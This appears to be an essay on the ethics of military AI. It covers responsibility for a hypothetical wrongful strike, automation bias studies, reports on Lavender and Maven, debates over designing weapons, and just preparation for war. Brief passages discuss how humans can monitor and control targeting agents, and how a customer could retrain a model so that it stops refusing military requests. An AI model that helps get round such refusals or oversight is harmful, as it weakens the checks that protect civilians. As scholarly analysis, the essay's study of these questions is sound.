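Simpson and Müller accept a smaller responsibility gap. A regulator sets how reliable a bridge must be, which they call its tolerance level, an engineer builds it to that standard, and drivers keep to the weight limit. One of them is to blame if the bridge falls down in ordinary conditions, but perhaps nobody is if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it. Simpson and Müller think a weapon could have a tolerance level too, such as one civilian attacked for every 100 combatants, and that nobody would be to blame for civilian deaths if everyone had met the standard. They add that the weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk must be as low as the technology allows.

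### What generality changes

Matthias's operating manual and Simpson and Müller's tolerance level both depend on a system having a stated purpose. A bridge can carry a sign giving its maximum load because everyone knows what a bridge is for, but a general-purpose model has no equivalent. Its developer may not have known that a ministry would use it to summarise reports about possible targets, so nobody decided what error rate was acceptable in those summaries. When something goes wrong, it is therefore unclear who has failed, even if the model learns nothing after its release and never acts without approval.

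This gap is easier to close than Sparrow's, because somebody can write the missing specification. A contractor can test whether a model summarises reports on suspected weapons stores, in three named languages, without omitting any mention of civilians, but not whether it is "good at intelligence". Anyone who uses a general model for a deadly purpose without such a test is negligent in much the same way as the person who gave the learner the keys. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, similarly concludes that commanders who authorise a system that nobody can reliably understand in its setting remain culpable, so a simple, predictable system may be ethically better than an advanced, inscrutable one.

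The customer often can't inspect a commercial model, and if the supplier replaces it with a new version, earlier test results may no longer apply.

Using one model in many roles also weakens the checks that armed forces rely on. Suppose an intelligence officer, a planner and a lawyer each ask the same model about a target. The commander sees three departments in agreement, but all three may have repeated the same mistake by the model.

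### One wrongful strike

Suppose an air force bombs a warehouse that it believes holds rockets, and kills 30 people from displaced families sheltering there. An informant had reported the rockets three weeks earlier. Two days before the strike, another source reported in a local dialect that families had moved in. A general-purpose model summarized both reports along with 200 others, and its summary included the rockets but not the families. The summary also listed three sources as confirming the rockets, although all three had repeated the same informant.

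| Who | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Long summaries sometimes omit conflicting details. The contract allowed any lawful use, but did not mention targets. | Told the customer how often this happens, or excluded targeting from the contract |
| Integrator, the contractor that built the model into the targeting software | The summaries would support strikes. None of the test reports was in dialect. | Tested reports in dialect, and made the software display the original of any report that might mention civilians |
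| Analyst | Summaries can be wrong. There were 60 sites to check in an eight-hour shift. | Opened the original reports, leaving other sites unchecked |
| Commander | The pace allowed eight minutes per site. Nobody had measured the errors in the summaries. | Slowed the pace, or sent a drone to look first |

There is no responsibility gap here. The commander is probably most to blame, for setting a pace that made checking impossible, followed by the integrator, for testing the wrong material. The analyst is less to blame than either, but is the easiest to charge because the analyst's name is on the approval. The developer's share of the blame depends on how much it knew, and it could have known a lot if its engineers worked alongside the planners, as OpenAI's contract permits.

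Suppose instead that the integrator had tested thousands of reports in dialect and found one serious omission in 5,000, and that this was another such omission. Suppose also that the commander had a drone watch the warehouse for a day, but the families stayed indoors. The deaths might then be nobody's fault, though the state would still owe the survivors compensation and a truthful account.

### Control and approval

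The analyst's approval of the strike was not meaningful human control, although the ministry could truthfully say that a human had approved it. The analyst had the power to refuse but lacked the time to check, and could not understand what was at stake without the second report. Approving a list is control only if the person can find out why each entry is there and can reject it without getting into trouble for slowing things down.

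An armed force could measure how carefully its analysts review an AI system's recommendations. Airports test their screeners with software that inserts pictures of guns into X-rays of ordinary luggage. A targeting team could add recommendations it knows are wrong, count how many the analysts reject, and remove them all before anyone can act on them. If the analysts approve nearly all of them, their review gives them little real control over the system.

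### Whether people trust the machine too much

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries responded to a machine's advice in a military task. Each person saw ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each plane was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

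After advice from the AI, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. People with a little knowledge of AI therefore seem most willing to defer to it. But some of the advice was right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, and the participants were ordinary members of the public.

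Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. Among only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates are about 8% and 18%. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested as when it was still in training, and thorough testing is a sensible reason to defer.

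The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time. This figure probably overstates their distrust, because it seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how a tired targeting team would perform in its third week of war. The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, which gives people a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate. A model that is right 98% of the time may therefore be harder to supervise than a mediocre one, because the analyst sees few errors.

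Operators can cause deaths by trusting a machine too little as well as by trusting it too much. In 2003, faults in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three friendly airmen. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

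### Reports from Gaza and Iran

The Israeli army said in 2023 that Gospel, one of its targeting systems in Gaza, helped it produce targets quickly. The most serious claims about Lavender, another of these systems, come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to *+972 Magazine* in 2024. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, that the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time, and that officers sometimes spent only 20 seconds reviewing a name. If the first two figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

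The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think reports that operators decided within seconds were probably incorrect. They think the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had accepted. If so, the people on the list may be no better off, but responsibility is easier to assign because commanders chose how much doubt to tolerate.

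Unlike these two systems, the US platform Maven now includes general-purpose models. Before 2026, a US Army corps found that 20 people using Maven could match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US commanders reportedly used Maven to get information in minutes that once took hours or days. These reports don't show what a language model contributed to any particular strike.

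*The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that a preliminary investigation found the United States at fault for a strike on an Iranian school. Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon what part AI had played, and one website called AI the likely cause. AI's role was still an allegation when Davidovic wrote in April.

### Agents that choose the evidence

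Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, is less worried about people trusting a machine too much than about what is left for them to judge. The paper examines agents built on language models that could combine sensor data, intercepted messages and reports, or manage a battle. It is unclear how far armed forces already use them this way. Four features make such agents attractive:

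- **Initiative:** the agent can send another drone to look, and determines when to ask a person for help.
- **Interpretation:** it can make sense of conflicting material, such as a video of four vehicles and a patrol's report of "a small convoy".
- **Goal-directed behaviour:** it breaks an order such as keeping control of the air over one sector into smaller goals, and reorders them as the situation changes.
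- **Dynamic memory:** it can raise its threat estimate because a similar radar pattern came before an earlier ambush.

Davidovic argues that human judgement counts only if it helps explain and justify why a force struck one target and not another. Much of that explanation is the evidence that reached the commander. If an agent gathered, interpreted and selected the evidence, the commander's approval explains little. Davidovic compares the commander to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because a police officer left out a video that proved the alibi. The officer's omission explains the mistake, even though the prosecutor signed the papers. Sparrow raised a similar worry in 2007 about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to label other aircraft as friend or foe.

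Davidovic considers two other ways to keep people involved. They could use their judgement earlier, when they design and test the agent, but its changing goals and memory put those decisions too far from the strike. They could also monitor the agent as it works, but it processes so much that they would need another AI system to monitor it.

One reply is that commanders have always depended on evidence that other people selected. A staff officer also leaves things out, and nobody concludes that the commander has stopped making decisions. Davidovic could answer that a commander can question a staff officer, and that the officer bears some of the responsibility, while an AI agent bears none.

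A person can make a real decision from a file that somebody else has sorted, which also limits what the prosecutor example shows. The prosecutor's judgement was worthless because the missing video would have changed it. If the officer had passed on everything important, the prosecutor would have made a real decision. Whether a commander makes a real decision therefore depends largely on how often an agent leaves out something that would have changed the commander's mind, and an armed force can test that.

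Better training for analysts would not be enough to answer Davidovic. The West Point cadets could reject bad advice in the easier rounds because they could see the aircraft for themselves. In the harder rounds, the picture completely hid one of the three identifying features, so no training would have let them check the answer. Nor would training let an analyst who sees only an agent's summary check whether it is right.

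Davidovic rejects only some military agents, mainly those that combine data or manage battles when this may lead to a killing. Human involvement can still reduce the risks of narrower tools, such as software that recognises objects for a one-way attack drone. The argument also does not rule out agents that write code, build simulations or check procurement rules, though Davidovic thinks armed forces need to work out what human involvement should mean for these agents too.

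Davidovic considers a ban on the unsuitable agents unrealistic, and warns that a final human signature may be "window dressing" that distracts from better safeguards. The paper recommends new kinds of testing, limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, and some controls that the language model does not interpret. Such a control might have saved the families in the warehouse if a fixed rule had sent every new report about a proposed target straight to a human translator, regardless of how the agent interpreted it.

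## Whether designing weapons can be permissible

The developer, the contractor, the analyst and the commander behind the warehouse strike could each have learned something beforehand about the strike, or at least about the war it was part of. A weapons designer usually can't know in advance which wars a design will be used in. Soviet factory workers in 1942 knew that the Red Army would use their tanks against the German invaders. But the engineers who had designed those tanks a few years earlier had produced plans that any later government could use for any purpose.

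John Forge, a philosopher at Sydney University, argues from this difference that nobody should ever design a weapon. Forge accepts that people may fight and build weapons to stop an aggressor, so the argument does not rest on pacifism.

### Forge's argument

In the 2021 debate between Galliott and Forge, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to harm people without justification.
2. It is also wrong to provide the means to harm people without justification.
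3. The only justification for either is good reason to believe that it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes.
4. People the designer will never meet can copy a design and use it for decades.
5. So a weapons designer can never have that good reason.
6. So it is always wrong to design a weapon.

In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), Forge calls premise 2 the "means principle". He has in mind an engineer who points out that nobody gets hurt in the laboratory, not even an animal, but who knows what a weapons laboratory produces. Most people already accept something like this principle, because they would blame a shopkeeper who sold a gun to a customer who had just said he planned to murder someone.

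The T-34 tank illustrates premise 4. Forge thinks Soviet factories were clearly right to build it for use against the German invasion. But Soviet troops used tanks of the same design against an uprising in East Germany in 1953 and a revolution in Hungary in 1956. The tank's chief designer, Mikhail Koshkin, had died in 1940.

His other main example is the Mauser carbine, the German army's standard infantry weapon early in the Second World War, which was based on an 1898 design. The Einsatzgruppen, the squads that murdered at least a million people after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, also carried it. Paul Mauser had died in 1914, and Forge does not blame him for the massacres. Forge holds that designers are responsible for providing a means to kill, but are responsible for particular killings only if they had reason to expect the weapon to be used in that conflict. On this view, the wrong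 in developing an autonomous weapon is complete once the design exists, before any army deploys it.

Forge denies that any weapon is defensive by nature, even if its designer intends it only for defense. When Ronald Reagan proposed a shield against Soviet missiles in 1983, the Soviet government feared that the United States could strike first and use the shield to stop the few missiles that survived. Precise weapons have the same problem. A guided bomb that lets an attacker destroy a bridge and spare the hospital next to it can also be aimed at the hospital.

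Forge was less strict before his 2019 book, in which he holds that designing weapons is neither permissible nor excusable. In *The Morality of weapons research* (2004), he allowed exceptions if there was a strong assurance that people would use the results only as a just means in a just cause. In 2007, he suggested that scientists should design weapons only when their country faced an immediate threat. They would hold the patents collectively and license them to the state, and any remaining weapons would be destroyed once the threat had passed. He admitted that this might be utopian.

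### What a design is for

Galliott objects that people also kill with cars, yet nobody thinks it wrong to design a car, and that Forge's reasoning would lead to giving up technology altogether. David Resnik had made a similar objection in a review of an earlier book by Forge.

Forge answers by distinguishing three purposes that an object can have:

- **Primary purpose:** what the designer designs it to do. An assault rifle is for killing or injuring people.
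- **Derivative purpose:** a use that works only because of the primary purpose. A guard can stop an attack by pointing the rifle, but only because it could kill.
- **Secondary purpose:** a fortuitous use that does not depend on the primary one. A soldier can put a flower in the barrel to cheer up the barracks.

Designers are always responsible for the primary purpose of what they design. They are not always responsible for a secondary one, so a truck's designer is not responsible for the deaths when a terrorist drives it into a crowd. Forge claims that weapons are the only objects whose primary purpose is to kill. Deterrence is only a derivative purpose, so designers cannot escape the argument by saying they wanted to deter a war. The United States, for example, kept cruise missiles in Europe to deter the Soviet bloc, then rearmed them after the Cold War and used them against Iraq.

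This answer works for trucks, but some military inventions are harder to classify. Forge counts Robert Watson-Watt, who developed radar for Britain's air defences, as a weapons designer, and includes command and communications software in weapons research. Radar helped fighter pilots find aircraft to shoot down, but airports now also use it to keep airliners apart.

The taxonomy also fits awkwardly with premise 4. That premise concerns what strangers may later do with a design, whatever its designer wanted, but the taxonomy exempts designers who wanted something harmless. Forge needs this exemption because without it he would have to condemn the design of trucks. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn’t Enough* (2026) argues that a focus on intent overlooks the harm that arises when research circulates and people repurpose it. For example, developers built contact-tracing apps to slow the spread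 of COVID-19, but the apps also raised fears of long-term surveillance.

### Three AI systems

Suppose a company trains a model to find artillery in drone footage and send the coordinates to gunners. The model fires nothing, but its primary purpose is to help people destroy what it finds, so Forge's argument applies in full. Premise 4 is even more plausible for this model than for a rifle. Copying a Kalashnikov takes steel, machine tools and skilled workers, whereas a stolen model is a file that anyone with suitable computers can run. Engineers could also retrain the model to find trucks or people far more easily than they could turn a tank into something else.

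Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model for office work, and two years later an army buys it to summarise reports about possible targets. On Forge's taxonomy, the company has not done weapons research, because it designed the model to write, summarise and answer questions. But unlike the flower, which no rifle designer expects, the army's use isn't fortuitous, because anyone who develops a leading model today can expect armies to want it.

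Forge's work on "dual use" technology, which has both good and harmful uses, offers a better test for this case. *A note on the definition of "dual use"* (Forge, 2010) suggests classifying a technology by whether people are able and willing to misuse it, not by whether misuse is merely possible. By that standard, a company's position can change over time. When Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed their Pentagon agreements in 2025, they could say they had developed their existing models mainly for other customers, but they developed later models knowing that the Pentagon was a customer.

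The idea of a primary purpose is also hard to apply to a general-purpose model. Its developers want it to do nearly anything a user asks in words, so summarizing target reports is arguably a use they designed it for. Rope is similar, since it is made for tying things, which includes tying up both boats and prisoners. Neither making rope nor developing a general-purpose model is weapons research. But a developer who regularly supplies a military can't claim to be surprised by military uses, just as a rope maker who delivers to a prison camp every week can't claim to be surprised that the rope is used on prisoners.

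In the third case, a contractor adapts a general-purpose model for the army, and the contractor's work has its own purpose. Training the model to rank targets is weapons research, even though the original developer did most of the work, but training it to answer combat medics' questions is not. The EdgeRunner model, whose tests covered both medicine and cyber operations, probably falls between the two. OpenAI could hardly have stopped that work because it had released the underlying model openly. But a company that sends its own engineers to help with such work shares in the contractor's purpose.

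So Forge's argument rules out the artillery finder and some adapted models, but not general-purpose models or AGI. This is an odd result if AGI could do far more damage than any rifle. Forge condemns designs for what they are meant to do, and nobody designs AGI to kill people, so opponents of AGI can't use his argument as it stands and need one about risk instead.

### Galliott's reply

Galliott agrees that designers are responsible for their weapons but draws the opposite conclusion. People with more power and resources have a greater duty to act when a problem arises, and weapons designers have plenty of both. States will keep settling some of their worst disputes by force, whatever conscientious engineers do. If those engineers withdraw, a less reputable manufacturer may take over, and correcting its mistakes later will cost more. An engineer at a responsible company can build in limits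 or turn down a particular project. But Galliott accepts that arms companies sometimes put profit before morality.

Galliott's main example is a weapon that recognises the Red Cross symbol and aborts the strike, even if someone has ordered it. Designers could also program in the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites. A ban on AI in weapons would prevent these safeguards. Galliott compares such a ban to the ban on tear gas in warfare, which may leave soldiers with no option but to shoot.

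Galliott's proposal is sensible and does not need general capability. An enemy could paint red crosses on its ammunition trucks, but sparing a few trucks would be tolerable. The harder problem is that the weapon's owner can switch off or even reverse the safeguard. Software that can recognise a hospital to spare it can also find one to bomb, as the guided bomb can. The safeguards would therefore prevent accidents but not deliberate attacks on civilians.

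Forge replies that nobody is to blame for merely failing to prevent harm, so an engineer who refuses to design a weapon does nothing wrong, even if a worse engineer takes the job. Forge adds that if everyone refused, there would be no new weapons. Galliott thinks this describes a fictional utopia. That objection seems fair, because the good that would come from everyone refusing doesn't settle whether an engineer should refuse when others won't.

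Failing to prevent harm also seems blameworthy in some cases. Most people would blame a strong swimmer who watched a child drown. Forge himself once seemed to think that scientists must do more than avoid harm. *The Responsible Scientist*, a review of his 2008 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a duty on scientists to look for opportunities to do good as well as to guard against doing harm.

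If Galliott's argument that the work would otherwise fall into worse hands needs no evidence, a chemist at a poison gas factory could use it to justify the job. Engineers who rely on it should be able to say which safeguard they would add, why a replacement would leave it out, and why the buyer could not remove it. Someone who trains a general-purpose model to refuse certain military requests may not be able to meet the last requirement, since a customer with a copy of the model can often retrain it to comply.

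Galliott also suggests that it can be wrong for designers to refuse work that everyone else has approved and requires of them. But many countries that conscript soldiers excuse conscientious objectors, and engineers should surely have as much freedom. If anyone has a duty to get a weapon designed, it is the state, which can hire willing people.

### Good reason and certainty

Alex Leveringhaus, a political theorist who has reviewed two of Forge's books, is a sympathetic critic. In the *Foreword* to the journal issue that carried the debate, Leveringhaus (2021) says that philosophers have often treated weapons technology as a mere technicality, and that few have done more than Forge to examine weapons research. In a review of Forge's 2019 book, *The Morality of Weapons Research*, Leveringhaus concluded that Forge had posed "a formidable challenge for practical ethics" but that how to deal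 with it "remains to be seen".

One promising response is to deny step 5. The test in premise 3 is whether a design will prevent at least as much harm as it causes overall. Forge often defends step 5 by saying that nobody can design a weapon that will have only justified uses. That is true, but having only justified uses is a much stricter standard than the one in premise 3. The T-34 had unjustified uses in Berlin and Budapest, but it also helped defeat an invader that was killing millions of people. Even if Koshkin had foreseen all of this, he might have had good reason to design it.

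Forge's best reply is probably that Koshkin could not have foreseen it, and that nobody can add up the effects of a design over a century. He puts the burden of proof on whoever provides the means to harm, so if the total effect is unknown, the design remains wrong. But an engineer whose country is under attack knows a good deal about the next two years, even if the next fifty are unknown. Whether Forge is right depends on how much the unknown effects should count against those the engineer can foresee, and Forge has not shown that the unknown effects must always count for more.

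The harm a design adds also depends on what people would have used otherwise. The Soviet army would have had some other tank in 1953. The Einsatzgruppen would have found another rifle, and did not need a good one to shoot unarmed people. But a better tank may decide a battle against an armed invader. Both of Forge's main examples suggest that a better conventional weapon may help people defend themselves more than it helps others commit massacres.

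This isn't true of every weapon. The physicist Leo Szilard pushed for an American atomic bomb because he feared a German one. But Germany was nowhere near building a bomb, the United States dropped two on Japan, and the implosion design from that project is still used in today's nuclear arsenals. Nobody could have done the same damage as quickly or cheaply with older bombs. Some AI may also be more like the bomb than the tank. A regime with plenty of rifles still has to find its opponents, and software can identify them from their phone records and friends. Octopus, the interceptor that protects Ukrainian towns from drones, looks much easier to justify. An aggressor could use it to shield its own launch sites, but it would do little to help carry out a massacre.

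Forge's abandoned licensing scheme may suit software better than rifles. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a customer, which Kalashnikov could not do. The developer loses this control if someone steals the model or the army holds its own copy. Governments may also punish a company that tries to limit how they use its model, as the Pentagon did by blacklisting Anthropic.

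### Preparing for war justly

Writers on just preparation for war offer conditions for when developing weapons is justified, though they address them mainly to states rather than designers. In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, Regan and Davidovic (2023) hold that a state may invest in AI weapons to protect its population, because other states are investing in them too. They count any system that uses AI to find or choose targets as an AI weapon, even if a person makes the final decision. They hold that a state that invests in these weapons has two obligations.

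It must test each weapon rigorously before deploying it, and check that the weapon can comply with the law. This includes verification, or checking whether the product meets its specification, and validation, or checking whether the specification suits the user's real goals. The artillery finder might meet its target of spotting 95% of guns in test footage and still fail validation because its users fight in forests and the footage shows open fields. Regan and Davidovic want states to repeat some of the tests whenever a weapon moves to a new environment, and to compare the weapon with the alternatives, including a person doing the same job. They like the idea of giving a system more freedom gradually, much as hospitals do with junior doctors.

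The state must also avoid creating a security dilemma, in which one country arms to feel safer, its rival feels less safe and arms in response, and both may deploy weapons they have barely tested. AI makes this more likely because a satellite photograph can show a rival's tanks but not the software inside them. States can reduce the danger by publishing how they test their systems, agreeing to keep autonomous weapons out of certain areas, and keeping AI out of nuclear weapons. They should also avoid talking about an "AI arms race" or claiming an overwhelming advantage.

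The United States is doing badly on that last point. Its military AI strategy refers to a race, and the Pentagon now has a "Super Intelligence Office". The Pentagon could easily change this language, so whether it does is a fair test of whether it takes the obligation seriously.

Regan and Davidovic suggest that AI made for weapons may worry rivals more than AI with broad uses does. This is probably true when the broad-use AI is a chatbot on an office network, but it is less clear when it is a general-purpose model on a classified network. A rival can't tell whether that model is sorting invoices or planning an attack, and may prepare for an attack.

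### Pfaff's tests

C. Anthony Pfaff, an ethicist at the US Army War College, sets out a longer list of conditions in *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020). Pfaff is concerned with technologies that change how armed forces compete, such as the submarine. Early submarines were slow and vulnerable, so navies used them against unarmed merchant ships, which broke the law of the time. States tried to enforce that law, then loosened it, but Germany and the United States both violated it in the Second World War. Pfaff wants states to consider such effects before they acquire a technology, and proposes three tests.

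The first test, **moral effect**, covers what a technology does to enemies, civilians, and a state's own soldiers and society. In the Gulf War, the Pentagon got permission to give troops a drug against nerve gas without their consent, partly because there was no time to test it properly. It had been stockpiling the drug for this use since 1986 without taking steps to collect the missing safety data. Many who took it later reported fatigue, headaches and other problems. An armed force that gives a language model to more than a million people in peacetime without measuring the model's errors may make the same excuse in wartime, that there is no time for proper testing.

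**Necessity** requires that a technology avoid a disadvantage that an enemy could exploit, not just provide an advantage. Pfaff takes this from Albert Einstein, who regretted urging Roosevelt to build the atomic bomb but said there was some justification in the danger that Germany would build one. A state must also consider less efficient but sustainable alternatives. Instead of giving tired pilots amphetamines, for example, an air force could train more crews or move its bases closer to the targets.

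The town's drone defence shows how this test would apply to a general-purpose model. The model fails the test for tracking drones, because ordinary filters do that well enough. It might pass the test for translating and sorting thousands of intercepted messages, if there weren't enough linguists to keep up. But gaining an advantage is hard to distinguish from avoiding a disadvantage, because two evenly matched rivals can each sincerely say they are only trying not to fall behind.

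**Proportionality** has three parts. The intended outcome must not be disproportionate. The state must consider each harm it can foresee, however unlikely, and ask whether the technology would still have been worth it if that harm occurred. It must also have controls ready for harms that nobody has foreseen, because, Pfaff argues, people can be blamed for ignoring the limits of their imagination, even though they can't be blamed for failing to imagine something.

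The rule about foreseen harms is too strict if any imaginable disaster is enough to rule out a technology. An army truck could hit a school bus, and the truck would not have been worth the children's lives. Armies still need trucks, and trucks are acceptable because such crashes are rare and drivers can make them rarer. Pfaff does ask states to prevent or reduce these harms, which is the more useful half of the rule. The list of foreseeable harms from a general-purpose model is nearly endless, so the rule has to take their likelihood into account.

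Pfaff differs most sharply from Forge in thinking that development is sometimes obligatory. It can be obligatory when a technology would make at least some people better off and nobody worse off, or when an enemy that had it could coerce the state's citizens and the state has no less risky way to resist. Pfaff would also allow a state to develop a weapon that breaks moral norms if the state works to ban or deter that weapon at the same time. Pfaff's precedent is Russia, which already had exploding bullets when it called the 1868 conference that banned small ones.

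### Conditions that need a known use

Pfaff, Regan and Davidovic mostly have in mind systems built for a specific task. The developer of a general-purpose model could only partly meet their conditions before anyone had chosen a military use for it.

| Condition | What somebody has to know | Can the developer meet it before a use is chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous testing (Regan and Davidovic) | The task, the users and the setting | Only for general faults, such as inventing facts |
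| No security dilemma (Regan and Davidovic) | How rivals will interpret the work | Partly, by being careful about claims and open about testing |
| Moral effect (Pfaff) | Whom the system will affect, and how | Mostly not |
| Necessity (Pfaff) | The disadvantage it avoids, and the alternatives | No |
| Proportionate outcome (Pfaff) | What the user intends | No |
| Foreseen harms (Pfaff) | What could go wrong | Partly, since some misuse is obvious in advance |
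| Controls for unforeseen harms (Pfaff) | Who has copies, and how to withdraw them | Yes, unless it releases the model openly |

The developer has the most influence over control of the model itself, which also matters most for Forge's worry about copying. Pfaff wants measures against proliferation in place when research on a technology begins. A company that releases a model openly and considers military use only afterwards has missed that chance. Testing by the first buyer does not make up for this, because another state can take the same model and skip the tests.

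Some of Pfaff's advice also assumes that technology starts in the armed forces and later reaches civilians. He warns, for instance, that the US Navy's needs shaped early nuclear reactors in ways that made them less efficient and riskier than the alternatives. General-purpose models have mostly moved from civilian to military use. Companies trained them for civilians, so by the time a defence ministry asks whether a model is necessary, the model already exists and the ministry can judge only whether to use it. Nobody applied the tests for just preparation to the decision to build it, and the developer may never have thought of that decision as preparing for war.

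The remaining conditions can be assessed only for a particular use. The Pentagon's agreements for "lawful operational use" do not specify one, so nobody could apply the necessity test to them. Officials could apply it to an agreement to translate captured documents by comparing the model with the linguists they already have. If the army later wanted the same model to suggest targets, it would have to assess that use separately.

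## Saving lives, defence and rivals as reasons to build

Governments often want someone to develop a general-purpose model even when they cannot yet say what they would use it for. They expect AI to save lives in war, protect the country, or stop a rival from getting ahead. All three are serious reasons, but they support building some systems much better than others.

### Fewer deaths

Bradley Strawser argued in 2010 that an air force should replace crewed aircraft with remotely piloted drones wherever the drones can do the job as well, because nobody should order a pilot to take a needless risk. An argument for autonomous weapons can start from the same duty:

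1. A state fighting a just war should not expose its soldiers to unnecessary risk.
2. Autonomous weapons would reduce that risk, and would be as effective and as lawful as the alternatives.
3. So the state should develop them, and use them once they are good enough.

Strawser himself does not accept 3. He thinks the objections to autonomous weapons are strong enough to override the duty. Autonomous weapons might also save few soldiers where drones are already in use, since a pilot at a base in Nevada is in no danger from the enemy.

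In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published on the Blog of the APA, the philosopher Erich Riesen defends the argument by widening premise 1. In his version, a state should also spare its soldiers needless guilt and psychological harm, such as depression and post-traumatic stress. If machines chose the targets, fewer people would have to decide who dies. Riesen assumes that the weapon would follow the law of war about as well as a drone crew does, so the argument does not need Arkin's stronger claim that machines would do better.

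Riesen supports the point about guilt with an example. A drone could kill three senior terrorists in a house, along with three civilians. The decision could be made by one commander or by the secret vote of a panel of eleven commanders, ethicists and civilians. Riesen prefers the panel, even if it is no more likely to decide correctly, because its members would share the blame for a wrong strike. On this view, bearing an eleventh of the blame is less than an eleventh as bad as bearing all of it. Autonomous weapons would similarly spread blame among designers, testers and regulators.

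But this reasoning favours a panel of 1,100 even more, since each member would feel almost no guilt. Guilt is useful partly because people who expect to feel it check again before they kill. Riesen answers that spreading the blame will not change how a machine behaves. That is true, but people still decide where to send the machine, and they may send it more freely if they expect to bear only a small share of the blame.

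Riesen's other argument concerns enemies and civilians. To Arkin's point about holding fire, Riesen adds that a robot could use non-lethal force where a soldier would have to shoot. The engineer John Canning hoped to build a machine that would target weapons instead of people, so a farmer who carried a rifle for protection would be disarmed rather than killed. Riesen accepts, however, that remotely controlled robots offer the same benefit.

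The political theorist Elke Schwarz thinks the casualty argument ignores how often people will use the weapons. In Computer Weekly's *AI interview*, she says that a decade of drone warfare did not necessarily reduce civilian casualties, because convenient weapons make governments more willing to use force. If a new weapon halves the number of civilians killed per strike but a force launches three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by 50%.

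Riesen replies that this objection applies to every weapon that makes fighting safer, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be worse than earlier ones in this respect. But it may have been right about the earlier weapons too. It is hard to test because the effect of a drone strike depends on what the government would otherwise have done. Drones probably saved civilians where the alternative was a ground invasion, and led to more deaths where the alternative was doing nothing. Readiness to use force can also be good. The United States might have intervened in Rwanda in 1994 if it had had robots to send. Eighteen American soldiers had died in a battle in Mogadishu the year before, and it kept its troops out of Rwanda while militias killed at least half a million people.

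Even if the casualty argument succeeds, it mostly favours narrow systems. Riesen describes these weapons as extremely specialised, and a guided bomb avoids hitting the house next door because it steers well. General capability would help mainly to prevent mistakes about what to attack. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The bombs landed where they were aimed, but the planners had the wrong location for their intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency. A general-purpose model that compared the target file with other records might have caught the mistake, but a person doing the same check might have caught it too.

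### Defence and deterrence

A state can also argue that it needs AI to protect itself:

1. A state may build what it needs to protect its people from attack.
2. Its rivals are adopting AI that it could not resist or deter without comparable AI of its own.
3. So it may build comparable AI.

Premise 1 is hard to deny for anyone who is not a pacifist. Premise 2 is less secure, because the best defence against a weapon is often a very different technology. For example, Octopus stops Geran drones with a short-range interceptor and a small image recogniser. A state that relies on this argument has to name the attack it fears and explain why the AI it wants would stop that attack better than something less dangerous.

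Deterrence means persuading an enemy not to attack, either by making the attack likely to fail or by threatening to retaliate. In both cases the enemy has to know roughly what the defending state can do. A government can parade its missiles, but it can't easily demonstrate a military AI model without helping the enemy to counter it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that current measurements of AI's abilities are often wrong. Two states could therefore go to war, each believing it would win.

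Some AI could weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to retaliate after a surprise attack. A system that could find submarines and mobile missile launchers would threaten that ability, although its owner could truthfully say that it protected cities from those missiles. The political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such systems. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government that feared losing its missiles, even mistakenly, could be quicker to fire in a crisis. Preserving deterrence is therefore a reason for a state not to build this kind of AI, however useful it would be in a war.

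Intentions are especially hard to judge when one model can do both civilian and military work. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, describes the problem from inside OpenAI. A state has good economic reasons to spread general-purpose models through its economy, but its rivals cannot tell what else it is doing with them. Only the weapons themselves are easy to recognise; the data, algorithms and chips look much the same whatever their purpose. A little extra training can convert a trained model to military work, and its files are small enough to move without anyone noticing.

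Hickey contrasts this with Aegis, the US Navy's missile defence system, which uses older and narrower software. In 2009 Vladimir Putin supported a plan to put Aegis in the Black Sea because it could do little against Russian missiles. This limitation let the United States show that it was worried about Iran. A general model that predicts the paths of medium-range missiles might also predict those of long-range ones, so the same deployment with such a model would be less reassuring to Russia. Hickey concedes that the interceptors would still need new hardware to stop a longer-range missile.

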